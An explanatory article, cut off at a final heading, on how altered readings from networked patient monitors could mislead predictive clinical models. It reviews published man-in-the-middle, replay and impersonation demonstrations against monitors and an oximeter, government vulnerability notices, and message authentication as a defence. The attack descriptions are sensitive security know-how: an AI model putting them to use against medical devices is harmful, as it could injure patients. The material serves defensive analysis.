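# Altered readings from connected patient monitors and their effect on predictive clinical models

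## How a patient's readings reach a predictive model

Many medical devices that measure the body now send their results over a network. A bedside monitor sends a heart rate every second, and a sensor under the skin sends a glucose value every five minutes. A continuing series of readings like these is called a sensor stream. Many of these streams feed predictive models, which are software that estimates a future or hidden state, such as whether a patient will deteriorate by tomorrow, whether a stretch of heartbeat contains a dangerous rhythm, or what a patient's blood sugar will be in half an hour. Developers usually fit these models to the records of past patients, though some models are based on equations from physiology instead.

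A predictive model works only from its inputs, so if someone changes a reading between the sensor and the software, the model calculates normally from a false value. The result may mislead a nurse or cause an insulin pump to give the wrong dose. How serious the danger is depends a good deal on the route the readings take, which is quite different on a hospital ward than in a patient's home.

### On the ward

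Suppose a patient recovering from surgery has an oxygen saturation reading of 91 percent. A clip on the finger shines light through the skin, and the bedside monitor computes the percentage from the light that gets through. The monitor displays the reading and sends it on, often to a central station where staff can watch many patients at once. Innolitics' *BeneVision Central Monitoring System* (2025) reproduces the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance summary for one such station, made by the Chinese manufacturer Mindray. The station receives readings over any combination of cable, Wi-Fi and WMTS, a radio service that US regulators reserve for medical telemetry. Patients who can walk wear a small transmitter. The station displays, stores, prints and forwards the readings, and it can send settings back to the bedside monitors. The FDA describes a comparable station from the German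 manufacturer Dräger, which also sounds patients' alarms at the central workstation.

So far the 91 has stayed on the monitor manufacturer's network. To reach the rest of the hospital, it passes through a gateway, a device or program that collects readings, often converts their format and passes them on. Dräger's gateway is a set of programs on a Windows server that connects the monitor network to the hospital network, according to the FDA's *510(k) Summary Infinity Gateway Suite VF9.1.1* (2024). (A 510(k) is a manufacturer's filing arguing that a new device is equivalent to one already on sale.) The gateway uses common healthcare formats such as HL7, a standard for exchanging clinical data, and also carries laboratory reports and admission details to the monitor network. The 2024 version encrypts traffic on the monitor network and communicates only with authenticated devices. The version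 the FDA cleared in 2022 did neither.

The gateway passes the number to the electronic health record, the hospital's file on the patient, where several commercial ward models read it. By then at least four machines have handled the 91: the monitor, the station, the gateway and the record. Where the number is altered determines which staff still see the correct one. A change between the monitor and the station would leave the bedside screen right and the station wrong. A change after the gateway would leave both screens right, but the record and every model that reads from it would have the wrong number.

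Many readings never travel this way. Nurses on general wards typically check vital signs in person, at least every eight hours, according to *Data availability and usability of a remote device for vital sign monitoring*, a single-hospital study of a wearable monitor that feeds readings into the record in real time. Wearables are meant to take readings between those checks. In *From perception to response*, Dong and Yang (2026) reviewed 32 studies of such devices on wards outside intensive care. They sorted the evidence by stage, from acquiring data through processing, modelling and alerting to clinicians' response and whether the hospital keeps the system going. The devices caught drops in oxygen and abnormal breathing rates that the spot checks missed. Evidence on the clinicians' response was much thinner, and only one of the 32 studies built a prediction model. Feeding continuous ward readings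 into a predictive model therefore appears to be an early practice, at least in the peer-reviewed clinical literature. However, Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, announced in November 2025 that its researchers had used data from wearables to predict deterioration up to 17 hours ahead.

### At home

Hospitals have traditionally monitored patients in buildings they control. Home monitoring moves the equipment outside those buildings and may involve an outside platform company, a cloud service and the public internet, according to *Securing Telehealth Remote Patient Monitoring Ecosystem*, a practice guide from NIST, the US standards agency. The guide makes the patient, the platform provider and the healthcare organisation each responsible for safeguarding their own part of the system. Patients therefore have to help secure their home network, usually without training.

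*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) traces how glucose readings reach d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses for people with diabetes. The patient's glucose is measured by a finger-prick meter or a continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor worn on the body. The reading reaches the app through the cloud, or the patient types it in. Some of the software runs on the phone and some may run on a remote server, and the physician has a separate interface to the same system.

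Fewer people see readings taken at home than readings taken on a ward, and there is often less to check them against. A nurse who doubts the record can look at the bedside monitor or the patient. Someone at home who doubts the glucose value on their phone may find that the dosing software uses the same data stream. They then have to rely on how they feel, or on a finger-prick test with a separate meter if they think to do one.

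### The models at the end of the route

The broadest use is warning that a patient is deteriorating. eCART, now in its fifth version, estimates the risk that an adult on a general ward will die or need intensive care. In *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, an entry in the model registry of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), the maker, AgileMD, reports an AUROC of 0.834 for predicting such events within 24 hours, from a study of nearly two million patient encounters. The AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who went on to deteriorate above one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. According to the same entry, eCART uses only vital signs that a health professional, such as a registered nurse, has confirmed, and ignores data streaming from monitors until then.

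Some predictive models warn of sepsis, the body's runaway response to infection. On 30 April 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared one from Bayesian Health that uses 115 items in the patient's record, including vital signs and laboratory results, and produces a new prediction within an hour of new data. If the risk is high, a flag reading "Sepsis Risk High" appears in the record with a summary of the factors that may have contributed. Clinicians must not treat the flag as the sole basis for a decision. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* summarises a 2022 study of more than 764,000 encounters at five US hospitals, in which sepsis patients were 18 percent less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the system's alerts. Patients whose clinicians respond quickly may differ in other ways, so the alerts may not account for the whole difference. Hospitals also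 use a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of health records. Its second version uses vital signs, nurses' assessments, diagnoses and medications, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes.

Intensive care software can receive readings much more directly from the sensors. The Etiometry Platform combines data from bedside devices with laboratory measurements and computes four risk indices, including one for inadequate delivery of oxygen. Its equations follow physiological principles and use parameters from the medical literature. In its April 2026 summary to the FDA, the manufacturer warns users to review the primary data and not to rely on the software as their only source of information about a patient. The summary does not mention a nurse confirming each value before the software uses it, as happens in eCART.

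Models that use the electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical trace of the heartbeat, take in hundreds of voltage samples a second, while a ward model takes in a handful of numbers per visit. Mitra and colleagues give the example of CardioLogs, a deep neural network for detecting abnormal rhythms in recordings from portable monitors. The recordings may travel over Bluetooth and the mobile phone network, and the model's output goes to a clinician, who decides on treatment.

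Glucose forecasting has the most direct effect on treatment, because its output can control an insulin pump. An automated insulin system combines a worn glucose sensor, a control algorithm and a pump. In the Omnipod 5 system, for example, an algorithm named SmartAdjust takes readings from a Dexcom sensor and sets the insulin dose. Mitra and colleagues class it as model-predictive control, in which the algorithm forecasts glucose with a mathematical model of the body, chooses the dose that gives the best forecast, and repeats the calculation when new readings arrive. They noted in 2025 that no automated system on the market used machine learning yet, though they expected that to change. The distinction matters little here, because a wrong glucose value produces a wrong forecast whether the model's equations came from a textbook or from data.

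### What can happen to a reading on the way

Security engineers distinguish interception from alteration. Interception means that someone reads data in transit without permission, for example by picking up the signal between a glucose sensor and a phone, which threatens the patient's privacy. Alteration means that someone changes the data. For example, the sensor sends 62, which is dangerously low, but the phone receives 162. Such changes can physically harm the patient. *Sensors for Context-Aware Smart Healthcare* (Batista, Moncusi et al., 2021), a survey of security in connected care, lists overtreatment, undertreatment and death among the possible results.

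Three properties describe a message that has come through properly:

- Integrity means that nobody has changed the reading since the device sent it. The sensor sent 62 and 62 arrived.
- Authenticity means that the reading comes from the device it claims to come from. A heart rate under the name of the monitor at bed 7 came from that monitor, and not from some other computer on the ward network.
- Freshness means that the reading is current. The oxygen value on the screen describes the patient now, and is not a genuine value from an hour ago.

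A message can be intact and authentic without being current. In a replay, someone resends genuine earlier readings as if they were current. A receiver that tests only integrity and authenticity would accept them, because the numbers are unaltered and came from the right device. Encryption alone does not prevent this, as Batista and colleagues explain, because a captured message can take effect a second time even if the person who captured it cannot read it.

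A reading can also have all three properties and still be false. If an electrode comes loose, the monitor may record a wrong heart rate and transmit it without any further error. Batista and colleagues define integrity more broadly, to include accuracy, and count hardware glitches among the threats to it. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it separates deliberate changes from unintended errors. The two need different remedies, and a defence against one may do nothing about the other.

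The person who alters the readings may be a man in the middle, who sits between two devices and can read or change their messages while each device accepts them as the other's. False data injection is the broader term for feeding invented or altered readings into a system by any route, including a compromised sensor or other connected equipment. Mitra and colleagues stress that an attacker might reach a model through other devices on the hospital network even if the machine that runs the model is secure.

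### The argument in five steps

Put together, the route and the definitions allow an exact statement of how an altered reading could injure someone.

1. Someone can change readings in transit.
2. Nothing in the communication rejects the changed readings.
3. The model's output moves enough to change a decision.
4. No automatic check catches the change.
5. No person catches it before the patient comes to harm.

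All five steps have to hold for the same system at the same time, but the evidence for them comes from separate studies. One team might show that a certain glucose meter accepts altered messages, and another that a research model forecasts badly from altered glucose values, without either showing that any patient owns equipment with both weaknesses. The argument fails if any step fails, so designers need to block only one. For example, a message authentication code can block the second step, however fragile the model is. The code is a short tag computed from the message and a secret key, and it lets the receiver detect any change to the message.

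The steps matter more in some systems than in others. With eCART, part of the human check comes before the model runs, when a nurse confirms the readings. The protection this gives presumably depends on what the nurse compares the number with. Looking at the patient would help, but clicking to accept the value on the screen would not if it had already changed on its way there. An automated insulin system has no such person between reading and dose, so it relies much more on automatic checks.

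The manufacturers' warnings against relying on a model alone depend on the last step, the clinician's check, and they protect better against false alarms than against missed deterioration. If altered readings make a healthy patient look ill, the model raises a flag, and the clinician who goes to the bed has a fair chance of finding the mistake. If they make a deteriorating patient look well, no flag prompts anyone to investigate, and the patient depends on the next routine check.

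Even a complete case for all five steps would show only that harm is possible. How often it would happen is a separate matter, and a simple expression keeps the two apart. Let $A$ be the number of serious attempts on a system in a year, and let $p_1$ to $p_5$ be the chance that each step holds in such an attempt, given that the earlier ones did. The expected number of injuries is

$$A \times p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5.$$

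Laboratory work can show that one of the $p$ values is above zero, and sometimes roughly how large it is, but it provides almost no information about $A$. The $p$ values also depend on the alteration. A large one is more likely to change the model's output, but a nurse or a range check is also more likely to flag it as implausible.

$A$ depends on motive and access. Batista and colleagues mention mostly financial motives, such as selling medical data on the black market or using false records to support fraudulent insurance claims, neither of which requires hurting anyone. Someone who wants to injure a particular patient has other means, many of them simpler, although a remote method might appeal to a person who cannot get near the patient or hopes to pass the injury off as the result of a malfunction.

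How an attacker could gain access varies from system to system. Mitra and colleagues examined 15 devices that use machine learning and judged 11 of them open to false data injection, based on known vulnerabilities and possible entry points in the surrounding equipment. They separate weaknesses that an attacker can use only from nearby from those that work at a distance, which may be the most useful distinction in their list for estimating risk. Someone who has to be within Bluetooth range of a patient can reach one person at a time, while a weakness in a cloud service could expose everyone whose readings pass through it.

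## Altering readings in transit: what has been shown on real devices

The argument that an altered reading can injure a patient assumes that someone can change readings between the device and the software. Researchers have tested this on real equipment. In 2018 a team at the security company McAfee changed the heart rate on a central station's display while the bedside monitor still showed the true one. Computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had earlier placed a laptop between a fingertip oxygen meter and the computer that normally received its readings. US government notices from 2025 and 2026 cover more equipment, but much of what they describe is a different kind of attack that needs a different remedy.

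### Alteration and its neighbours

The table shows what six kinds of attack would do to the oxygen saturation reading from the earlier example, 91 percent, as it travels from a bedside monitor to a central station. Where an attack produces a false value, that value is 97 percent, which would look healthy.

| Kind of attack | What happens to the 91 | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | Someone else reads it. The station still shows 91. | Encryption |
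| Alteration in transit | The monitor sends 91 and the station receives 97. | A message authentication code |
| Replay | The station receives a genuine 97 from this morning. | A counter or time stamp inside the protected message |
| Impersonation | Another computer sends 97 under the monitor's name. | Proof of identity, based on a key that only the real monitor holds |
| Interference with the sensor | The clip measures wrongly, so the monitor itself sends 97. | A second measurement, or a look at the patient |
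| Malware on the receiving computer | The 91 arrives intact and software there turns it into 97. | Updates and tight control over what runs on that computer |

These defences cannot replace one another. Encryption does not stop an attacker from replaying old readings, and some forms of it do not reliably reveal altered ones. A message authentication code would reveal a change made in transit, but it would not help against a disturbed sensor, because the monitor would compute a valid tag for the wrong number. It also would not help against malware on the station, which changes the number after the station has checked the tag.

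In practice, these kinds of attack overlap. An attacker between two devices generally has to impersonate each to the other before changing anything, so a receiver that requires proof of identity also prevents much of the alteration. An attacker can also block the readings. This is dangerous too, but a missing value on the display gives staff a reason to check, unlike a believable false reading such as 97.

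### A gateway changes every reading

Gateways complicate this scheme because hospitals install them to change readings. *Eclipse Open Integration Engine* (Delgado, 2026) explains that hospitals, clinics and laboratories run on many different systems that were not designed to exchange data. If a monitor sends a temperature of 101.3 degrees Fahrenheit under the manufacturer's own code, and the health record expects Celsius and a standard code, the gateway converts the reading to 38.5 and replaces the code. It may also keep only one of the 60 heart rates a monitor sends each minute.

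Taken literally, integrity means that nobody has changed a reading since the device sent it. All of these values fail that definition, although nothing has gone wrong. A usable definition has to allow changes that the hospital has authorised and that keep the clinical meaning. Under that definition, a temperature of 101.3°F can be sent as 38.5°C but not as 37.0°C, whether the wrong value comes from an attacker or from a programmer's mistake in the conversion.

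Converting a reading also invalidates the monitor's tag, because a message authentication code covers the exact message. The gateway therefore has to check the monitor's tag, convert the reading and attach its own tag. The record system can use the new tag to verify that the gateway sent 38.5, but not that the monitor sent 101.3. An attacker who controls the gateway can attach valid tags to false readings, even if the connections on both sides are encrypted.

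This counts as alteration in transit for the five-step argument, because the number changes between the sensor and the model while the bedside screen stays correct. For choosing a defence, it belongs with malware, because the remedy is to protect the gateway by updating its software, limiting who can log in, and perhaps keeping the monitor's original tagged message next to the converted one so that a later check can compare them.

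### A false heart rate at the central station

McAfee's *80 to 0 in Under 5 Seconds* reports a test of whether someone could modify a patient's vital signs in real time as they crossed a network. The researchers used eBay to buy a bedside monitor that measured heartbeat, oxygen level and blood pressure, and a compatible central station. The manufacturer, which the article does not name, produced both around 2004, and several local hospitals confirmed that they still used these models. A simulator costing less than $100 supplied an artificial heartbeat in place of a patient's, and the monitor, the station and the researchers' computer shared one small network.

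The team got two results, only one of which involved altering readings. In the other, they switched off the real monitor and used a small computer to send the station a recording of an earlier heartbeat. The station displayed a steady 80 beats a minute, as if a patient were still connected. This attack combines replay with impersonation. The first attempts failed because the station required more than the recording alone, but nothing it required was secret. The equipment could not check whether data was authentic or recent.

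In the other experiment, the monitor stayed on and kept measuring. The researchers' computer intercepted its readings and sent false ones in their place, so the station displayed 180 beats a minute while the bedside screen kept showing the true rate. The article's title describes a fall to zero, but the team chose 180 for its videos because it was more alarming. The experiment establishes step one of the argument for this pair of devices, since a reading changed in transit. It also nearly establishes step two, since nothing in the communication rejected the false value.

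An attacker would need to be on the same network as the devices and know how they communicate. McAfee added that the changed values would have to be believable to clinicians. The article lists encryption, authentication and isolated networks as remedies.

Shaun Nordeck, the physician who advised the team, said a short burst of abnormal rhythm would generally lead the nurse or technician at the station to page a doctor, who would typically ask for a printout from the same station. The doctor would then be checking the reading against the same false data. A new ECG at the bedside would be independent of that data, but a normal result would not rule out an abnormal rhythm that seemed to come and go.

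McAfee tested one pair of devices on a bench, with no health record, predictive model or nurse, and did not follow the altered readings beyond the display. The reading a model would have received depends on where it gets its data. Software that reads from the station, or from anything the station feeds, would have used the false reading of 180. eCART uses vital signs only after a professional confirms them, so it might have avoided the false reading if the nurse had confirmed them at the bedside.

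### A laptop between an oximeter and its computer

In *Securing Legacy Mobile Medical Devices*, Pournaghshband, Sarrafzadeh and Reiher studied the Nonin Onyx II 9550, a fingertip pulse oximeter that a patient might take home. It reached the US market in 2008. The oximeter measures pulse rate and oxygen saturation and sends them by Bluetooth, over several metres, to a phone, a home computer or a hospital system. The receiving device may forward them to a clinic.

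Using only the user's manual and some public information, the team placed a laptop between the oximeter and its computer. They found that the oximeter sent its readings unencrypted and would communicate with an intermediary that had not proved its identity. Commands sent to the oximeter had no time stamp, so an old command could work a second time. The researchers said the same attack would work with little modification on other devices, including a blood pressure monitor from A&D Medical.

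They assumed that the attacker knew the device's type and model, knew the code that pairs it with a computer, and was within Bluetooth range of both. They considered the assumption about the code modest for devices of this sort.

Their paper is weaker evidence about altered readings than McAfee's article. They wrote that someone in the middle could change the oximeter's readings, resend old ones or invent new ones, which is easy to believe because the readings had no protection. But they don't report putting a specific false saturation on a screen, or anything equivalent to McAfee's 180. They demonstrated that someone could get into the middle, and the ability to alter readings is a short inference from that.

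Their example of the risk is a patient whose heart rate monitor sends readings to a doctor through a home computer. A faked heart attack could lead to unnecessary emergency treatment, and they considered hiding the signs of a real one even worse. The team also built a companion device to authenticate and encrypt the readings, but the short link from the oximeter to the companion stayed exposed because they could not alter the oximeter.

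### What the official notices describe

Notices from government agencies describe vulnerabilities that someone could exploit. They rarely report an experiment with a patient's readings, so they are a different kind of evidence from McAfee's.

The best-known recent case is the CMS8000, a bedside monitor from the Chinese manufacturer Contec. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) appeared on 30 January 2025 and also covers a relabelled version, the Epsimed MN-120. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which warns US organisations about weaknesses in their computer systems, published a technical advisory on the same day, CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor* (2025). Between them the agencies described three problems, and CISA added a further hidden function in February:

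- Someone could take control of the monitor remotely. CISA rated this 9.8 out of 10 for severity. All the vulnerable monitors on one network could fall at the same time.
- The monitor's software contains a backdoor, a hidden function that the owners were never told about. It tries to connect to a fixed outside address, bypassing the device's own network settings.
- When a patient is attached, the monitor sends that patient's data to an outside address as plain text.

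CISA mentions a party in the middle only for the plain-text problem, where the danger is eavesdropping. Its severity score for that problem rates the effect on confidentiality as high and the effect on integrity as none. To corrupt readings, someone would use the other weaknesses to take over the monitor itself. The FDA gives corrupted data as an example of what could follow, and CISA warned in a separate fact sheet, *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, that the backdoor could allow changes to the device that put patients at risk.

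This is worse for ward staff than McAfee's attack, which left the bedside screen correct, so anyone who checked it would have found the error. A compromised monitor might also show the false number on its own screen, and checking that screen would then seem to confirm the reading. The FDA therefore told health care providers to look for inconsistencies between the displayed vital signs and the patient's physical state.

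CISA recommended taking the monitors off hospital networks. Contec's eventual patch, which the FDA announced in July 2025, has much the same effect because it removes networking altogether. Staff can read a patched monitor only in the patient's presence. Both agencies said in their notices that they knew of no one having exploited the flaws, and the FDA said it knew of no injuries.

Hospital integration software raises the gateway problem again. Mirth Connect is a widely used program for converting and routing clinical data. NextGen Healthcare's *Mirth Connect*, the maker's product page, puts its use at over 40 countries and a third of all public health information exchanges, the networks through which separate providers share records. Several warnings have concerned it:

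- In November 2023 the device manufacturer Medtronic (2023) told customers that two vulnerabilities in Mirth Connect let attackers run commands on the server that hosts it. They affected a Medtronic product, Mainspring data express. The company knew of no attacks or harm.
- On 20 May 2024 CISA added a critical Mirth Connect flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Critical NextGen Healthcare Mirth Connect Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation*.
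- In September 2026 came three more, all of high severity. The HIPAA Journal's *High Severity Vulnerabilities Identified in NextGen Healthcare Mirth Connect* gives the likely results as stolen data and interrupted service. NextGen has fixed them.
- On 1 December 2026 CISA published a medical advisory on the same product. Japan Vulnerability Notes' *CISA ICS Advisory / ICS Medical Advisory* (2026) lists it by number and product and refers readers to CISA for the details.

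These reports do not describe anyone changing a patient's readings. We can only infer their relevance to step one, since a person who can run commands on the machine that converts the values may also be able to change what it sends on. The 2024 entry in CISA's catalogue shows that attackers have used a flaw in this kind of software outside the laboratory, but not what they did with it.

Abhinav Agarwal, the researcher who found the September flaws, called Mirth Connect "effectively a switchboard between healthcare systems". He noted that a hospital may own a copy without knowing it, because suppliers resell the software or build it into other products. Medtronic's bulletin is an example. A hospital that lists only the gateways it bought under the Mirth Connect name may miss one.

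### Where the 53 percent comes from

Papers in this field often cite the statistic that 53 percent of connected medical devices have a known critical vulnerability. This does not mean that someone could falsify about half of all monitor readings.

The FBI's September 2022 notice to industry, *Unpatched and Outdated Medical Devices Provide Cyber Attack Opportunities*, attributes the number to research by an unnamed cybersecurity firm. The firm is Cynerio, which sells security for hospital devices. The press release that announced the result in January 2022, *Cynerio Research Finds Critical Medical Device Risks Continue to Threaten Hospital Security* (Hahn, 2022), gives it as 53 percent of "connected medical devices and other IoT devices in hospitals". IoT, the internet of things, covers networked equipment of every sort. The FBI kept that wording, but ZDNet's *More than half of medical devices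 found to have critical vulnerabilities* left out the other devices and described all ten million items in the sample as medical.

Cynerio listened passively to network traffic at its customers' sites, identified the connected devices and matched them with known weaknesses. The sample covered more than 10 million devices at over 300 hospitals and other facilities, all of which had installed Cynerio's product. These customers may be more careful than other hospitals, or they may have bought the product because they had a problem, so it is hard to guess whether the selection raises or lowers the number.

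The bigger difficulty is that Cynerio's critical vulnerabilities include ones that could interrupt a service or expose private data without affecting any reading. The most common risks it found were default passwords and settings. Intravenous pumps made up 38 percent of a typical hospital's healthcare IoT devices, and 73 percent of the pumps had a vulnerability, so vulnerable pumps made up about 28 percent of all those devices. Cynerio may not have used identical categories for each figure, but pumps could well account for a large part of the 53 percent, and they mainly deliver fluid and drugs rather than supply heart rates to a predictive model.

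Attackers may also be unable to reach a device that has a flaw. Cynerio itself estimated that network segmentation, dividing a hospital's network into parts that cannot freely communicate, could address over 90 percent of the critical risks. The same monitor may therefore be more exposed in one hospital than in another.

The figure could also understate how many streams can be altered. The monitor McAfee tested and the UCLA oximeter sent their data without protection by design, and a survey that matches devices with published flaws might miss such a weakness if nobody had catalogued it. To measure how many streams are open to alteration, someone would have to sample streams and test whether each receiver accepts a changed value. Cynerio did not attempt this, so its percentage cannot be used to estimate $p_1$, the chance that an attacker who tries to change a reading succeeds.

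### Old equipment, and attackers who are already inside

One fair criticism of this evidence is that the hardware is old and manufacturers have since learned something about security. McAfee's devices dated from around 2004 and the oximeter from 2008. Even the Contec monitor in the 2025 notices came on the market around 2005, according to Englert, writing in a trade magazine for hospital equipment technicians.

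Hospitals replace equipment slowly, however. The FBI notice puts the working life of medical hardware at 10 to 30 years, while support for its software can end much sooner. A monitor built in 2004 could therefore remain in use until as late as 2034. In its 2026 bulletin *Active Exploitations of an 11 Year Old Critical Telnetd Vulnerability*, Health-ISAC, an organisation through which health care bodies share security warnings, still lists older patient monitors among the devices that rely on Telnet, an outdated method of remote login.

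Equipment described as old may also be fairly recent. Dräger's gateway, for example, gained encryption and device authentication only with the 2024 version. Even allowing for the equipment's age, the demonstrations show that some equipment in clinical use accepted false readings or had no protection against them, but not how common this is among today's monitors. McAfee's result can't be assumed to hold for a current model without testing it.

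The other objection is that the attacker must already be on the network or near the patient. McAfee accepted this, noting that if a hospital follows the usual advice and runs its monitors on an isolated network, an attacker would need physical access to that network. This requirement probably makes $A$, the number of serious attempts in a year, a good deal smaller. It does not reduce the chance of success for someone who has already got in. That chance seems high for equipment like that McAfee tested, since nothing in the devices prevented readings from being altered.

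This is reassuring only to the extent that hospitals keep outsiders off their networks, and the Contec case is discouraging on that point. A monitor that automatically contacts an outside address can open a path into the network from inside the building. The FDA warned that the network such a monitor had been connected to might also be compromised. A hospital with a locked equipment room and a sensible network plan could still have introduced this weakness by buying the monitor.

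Distance protects oximeter patients better than patients monitored over a ward network. One intruder on a ward network could in principle falsify readings from several beds at a central station, while the UCLA attacker has to know the device and stay within a few metres of one patient. This protection covers only the Bluetooth link and ends once the home computer forwards the readings to a clinic. The UCLA team did not test that part of the route.

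## How device communication protects the integrity of readings

McAfee's central station displayed 180 beats a minute because nothing in the messages it received showed whether the monitor or someone else had written them. Engineers solved this problem decades ago, and banking websites rely on the solution. When a medical device uses it properly, the receiver rejects the changed reading, so step two of the argument fails for that connection. Proper use matters because a connection can have encryption and error checks and still let a changed heart rate through.

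### Why encryption and checksums are not enough

For example, a monitor might send a heart rate of 142, and someone might change it to 82 in transit so that a racing heart looks normal. The message also contains the time, 14:05, and a sequence number, which is 600 because the monitor has been sending one message a second for ten minutes.

An error-detecting checksum is a number that the sender calculates from the message using a public rule. The simplest rule is to add the values, as in 142 + 600 + 1405 = 2147. If radio interference garbles a digit, the total no longer matches and the station can request the message again. Real devices use the cyclic redundancy check, which catches many errors that addition misses. But because the rule is public, a person who changes 142 to 82 can also replace 2147 with 2087, and the total will still match.

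Encryption hides a reading from people without the key, but it doesn't always stop them from changing it. A very crude cipher might add a secret number, 517, to each heart rate, so that 142 travels as 659. If someone changes 659 to 599 on the way, the station subtracts 517 as usual and gets 82. That person doesn't need to know the secret number or the true heart rate. Some real ciphers have the same weakness when a device uses them alone, so modern designs combine encryption with a message authentication code to detect such changes.

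Only the monitor and the station hold the secret key used to compute a message's authentication tag, so anyone else who changes the message cannot compute the matching tag. The tag does not hide the message, so anyone on the network can read a heart rate sent without encryption. A hospital that wants to protect privacy as well as integrity needs both the tag and encryption.

### A heart rate with a tag

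A small example shows how this works. Let the key consist of four secret numbers, 37, 512, 88 and 2401, and let the monitor compute the tag $t$ like this:

$$t = (37 \times \text{rate} + 512 \times \text{number} + 88 \times \text{time} + 2401) \bmod 9973$$

The last part means that the monitor divides the total by 9973 and keeps only the remainder. For the message above, the total is 5,254 + 307,200 + 123,640 + 2,401 = 438,495, and the remainder is 9656. The monitor sends the three values with 9656 attached as the tag. The station, which has the same key, repeats the calculation on the values it receives and compares the result with the tag.

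| What happened | Rate, number, time | Tag received | Tag the station computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 142, 600, 14:05 | 9656 | 9656 | Accepted |
| Someone changed the rate | 82, 600, 14:05 | 9656 | 7436 | Rejected, wrong tag |
| Someone resent a message from 14:00 | 82, 300, 14:00 | 2991 | 2991 | Rejected, old number |
| Someone resent it with a new number | 82, 601, 14:00 | 2991 | 7508 | Rejected, wrong tag |
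| An electrode came loose and the monitor measured 82 | 82, 600, 14:05 | 7436 | 7436 | Accepted |

Lowering the rate by 60 changes the correct tag by 60 × 37, so only someone who knows the secret number 37 can work out the new tag. If the monitor picked its secret numbers at random, a guess at the new tag succeeds about once in 10,000 tries.

The replayed message has a valid tag, because the monitor did send 82 at 14:00, when the patient was calmer. The station can reject it only because it stores the highest message number it has accepted so far, 600, and discards any message with that number or lower. Giving the old message a higher number also fails, because the tag was computed partly from the original number and would no longer match.

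A sequence number does not show how old a message is. If a congested network or a person holds back every message from 601 onwards and delivers them in order ten minutes late, the tags still match and the numbers still follow on. Only the time in each message shows that the station is displaying old readings. To use that time, the monitor and the station need clocks that roughly agree, and the designer has to decide how late is too late. The counter may also restart from 1 after a power cut. The usual remedy is to agree on a new key for each session, so that no tag from an earlier session is valid.

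A valid tag shows that nobody changed the message after it left the monitor. If a loose electrode produces a wrong reading, or somebody has taken control of the monitor, the monitor still computes a valid tag. Detecting these problems requires another check, such as a second measurement or software that examines the data for signs of trouble.

The tag also protects only the fields used to compute it. A glucose value of 5.5 is normal in millimoles per litre but close to unsurvivable in milligrams per decilitre, so a tag that covers the number but not the unit gives little protection. Nor does a valid tag show that a reading is assigned to the right patient. If staff move a new patient into bed 7 and nobody updates the station, every message from that bed is intact, authentic and fresh, but goes into the wrong person's record.

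The formula above is only good for teaching. With one key and four unknown numbers, anyone who collected a few messages could solve for the key using school algebra. Real codes mix the key and the message so thoroughly that this does not work. One of the most common, HMAC, is

$$\text{HMAC}(K, m) = H\big((K \oplus \text{opad}) \,\|\, H((K \oplus \text{ipad}) \,\|\, m)\big)$$

Here $K$ is the key, $m$ is the message, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string that changes completely if a single character of the message changes. The symbol $\oplus$ combines two strings bit by bit, $\|$ joins them end to end, and opad and ipad are fixed public constants. Real tags are also longer, and a guess at a 128-bit tag has about one chance in $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ of being correct.

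### Protecting each link or the whole route

The example has one sender and one receiver, but the oxygen reading on the ward passed through a monitor, a central station, a gateway and a health record before any model used it. Designers can protect such a route in two ways.

In link-by-link protection, each pair of neighboring machines shares its own key, such as the monitor and the station or the station and the gateway, and each machine attaches a new tag for the next leg. This stops attackers on the cables or radio links between machines from altering readings undetected, but an attacker who controls any machine on the route, not only the gateway, can forge them.

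With end-to-end protection, the monitor's tag stays with the reading until the software that uses the reading checks the tag. The station and the gateway can pass the message along but cannot change it unnoticed. This is clearly better for the five-step argument because three fewer machines have to be secure. Two practical difficulties make it hard to do on a ward.

A gateway's conversions invalidate the monitor's authentication tag. Keeping the original message solves this for a change of unit, because any later program can check the original and redo the conversion. An average of sixty heart rates is harder to verify because the monitor never sent it, so the record would have to keep all sixty original messages.

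The other difficulty is that a message authentication code uses the same key to make and check a tag, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. If the station, the gateway, the record and the model all hold the monitor's key, each can again invent readings. A digital signature avoids this by using a pair of keys. The monitor signs with a private key that never leaves it, and everyone else checks with a matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. Signatures are larger and slower than tags, and this overhead accumulates for a device that sends a number every second.

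Home monitoring has the same structure, with less control over the intermediate device. A glucose sensor may have a protected radio link to the phone, and the phone a protected connection to the cloud, but neither protects the glucose value while the phone app is handling it.

### How a device proves its identity

A shared key proves identity only if the right two devices share it. If a monitor sets up a key with an impostor, it will exchange properly protected messages with that impostor. The devices therefore need to verify each other's identity before the first reading, usually in one of two ways.

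A certificate is an electronic document that links a device's name to its public key and carries the digital signature of an authority that both sides trust. The station sends the monitor a random number, the monitor signs it with its private key, and the station checks the signature against the public key in the certificate. Someone who steals a copy of the certificate can't pass this check without the private key.

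On the web, usually only the server has a certificate. A customer's laptop does not need one to connect to a bank's website, because the bank can ask for a password afterwards. If a hospital connects its monitors to the station in the same way, a monitor can verify the station's identity, but the station cannot verify the monitor's. The integrity of readings depends on the station verifying the monitor, so both sides should have certificates.

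Pairing lets two devices that share no trusted authority, such as a finger-clip oximeter and a phone, agree on a key when they first connect. A person types a code from one device into the other or confirms that both screens show the same six digits. An attacker between the devices would have to set up a separate key with each, so the digits would almost certainly differ. This protection depends on the person actually comparing the digits and on any typed code being secret, which the UCLA team thought was a poor assumption for oximeters like the one they studied. Many sensors have no screen or keypad, and they often pair without any comparison. Someone who starts listening after such a pairing learns nothing, but an attacker who was between the devices during pairing remains there.

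### HL7 and TLS

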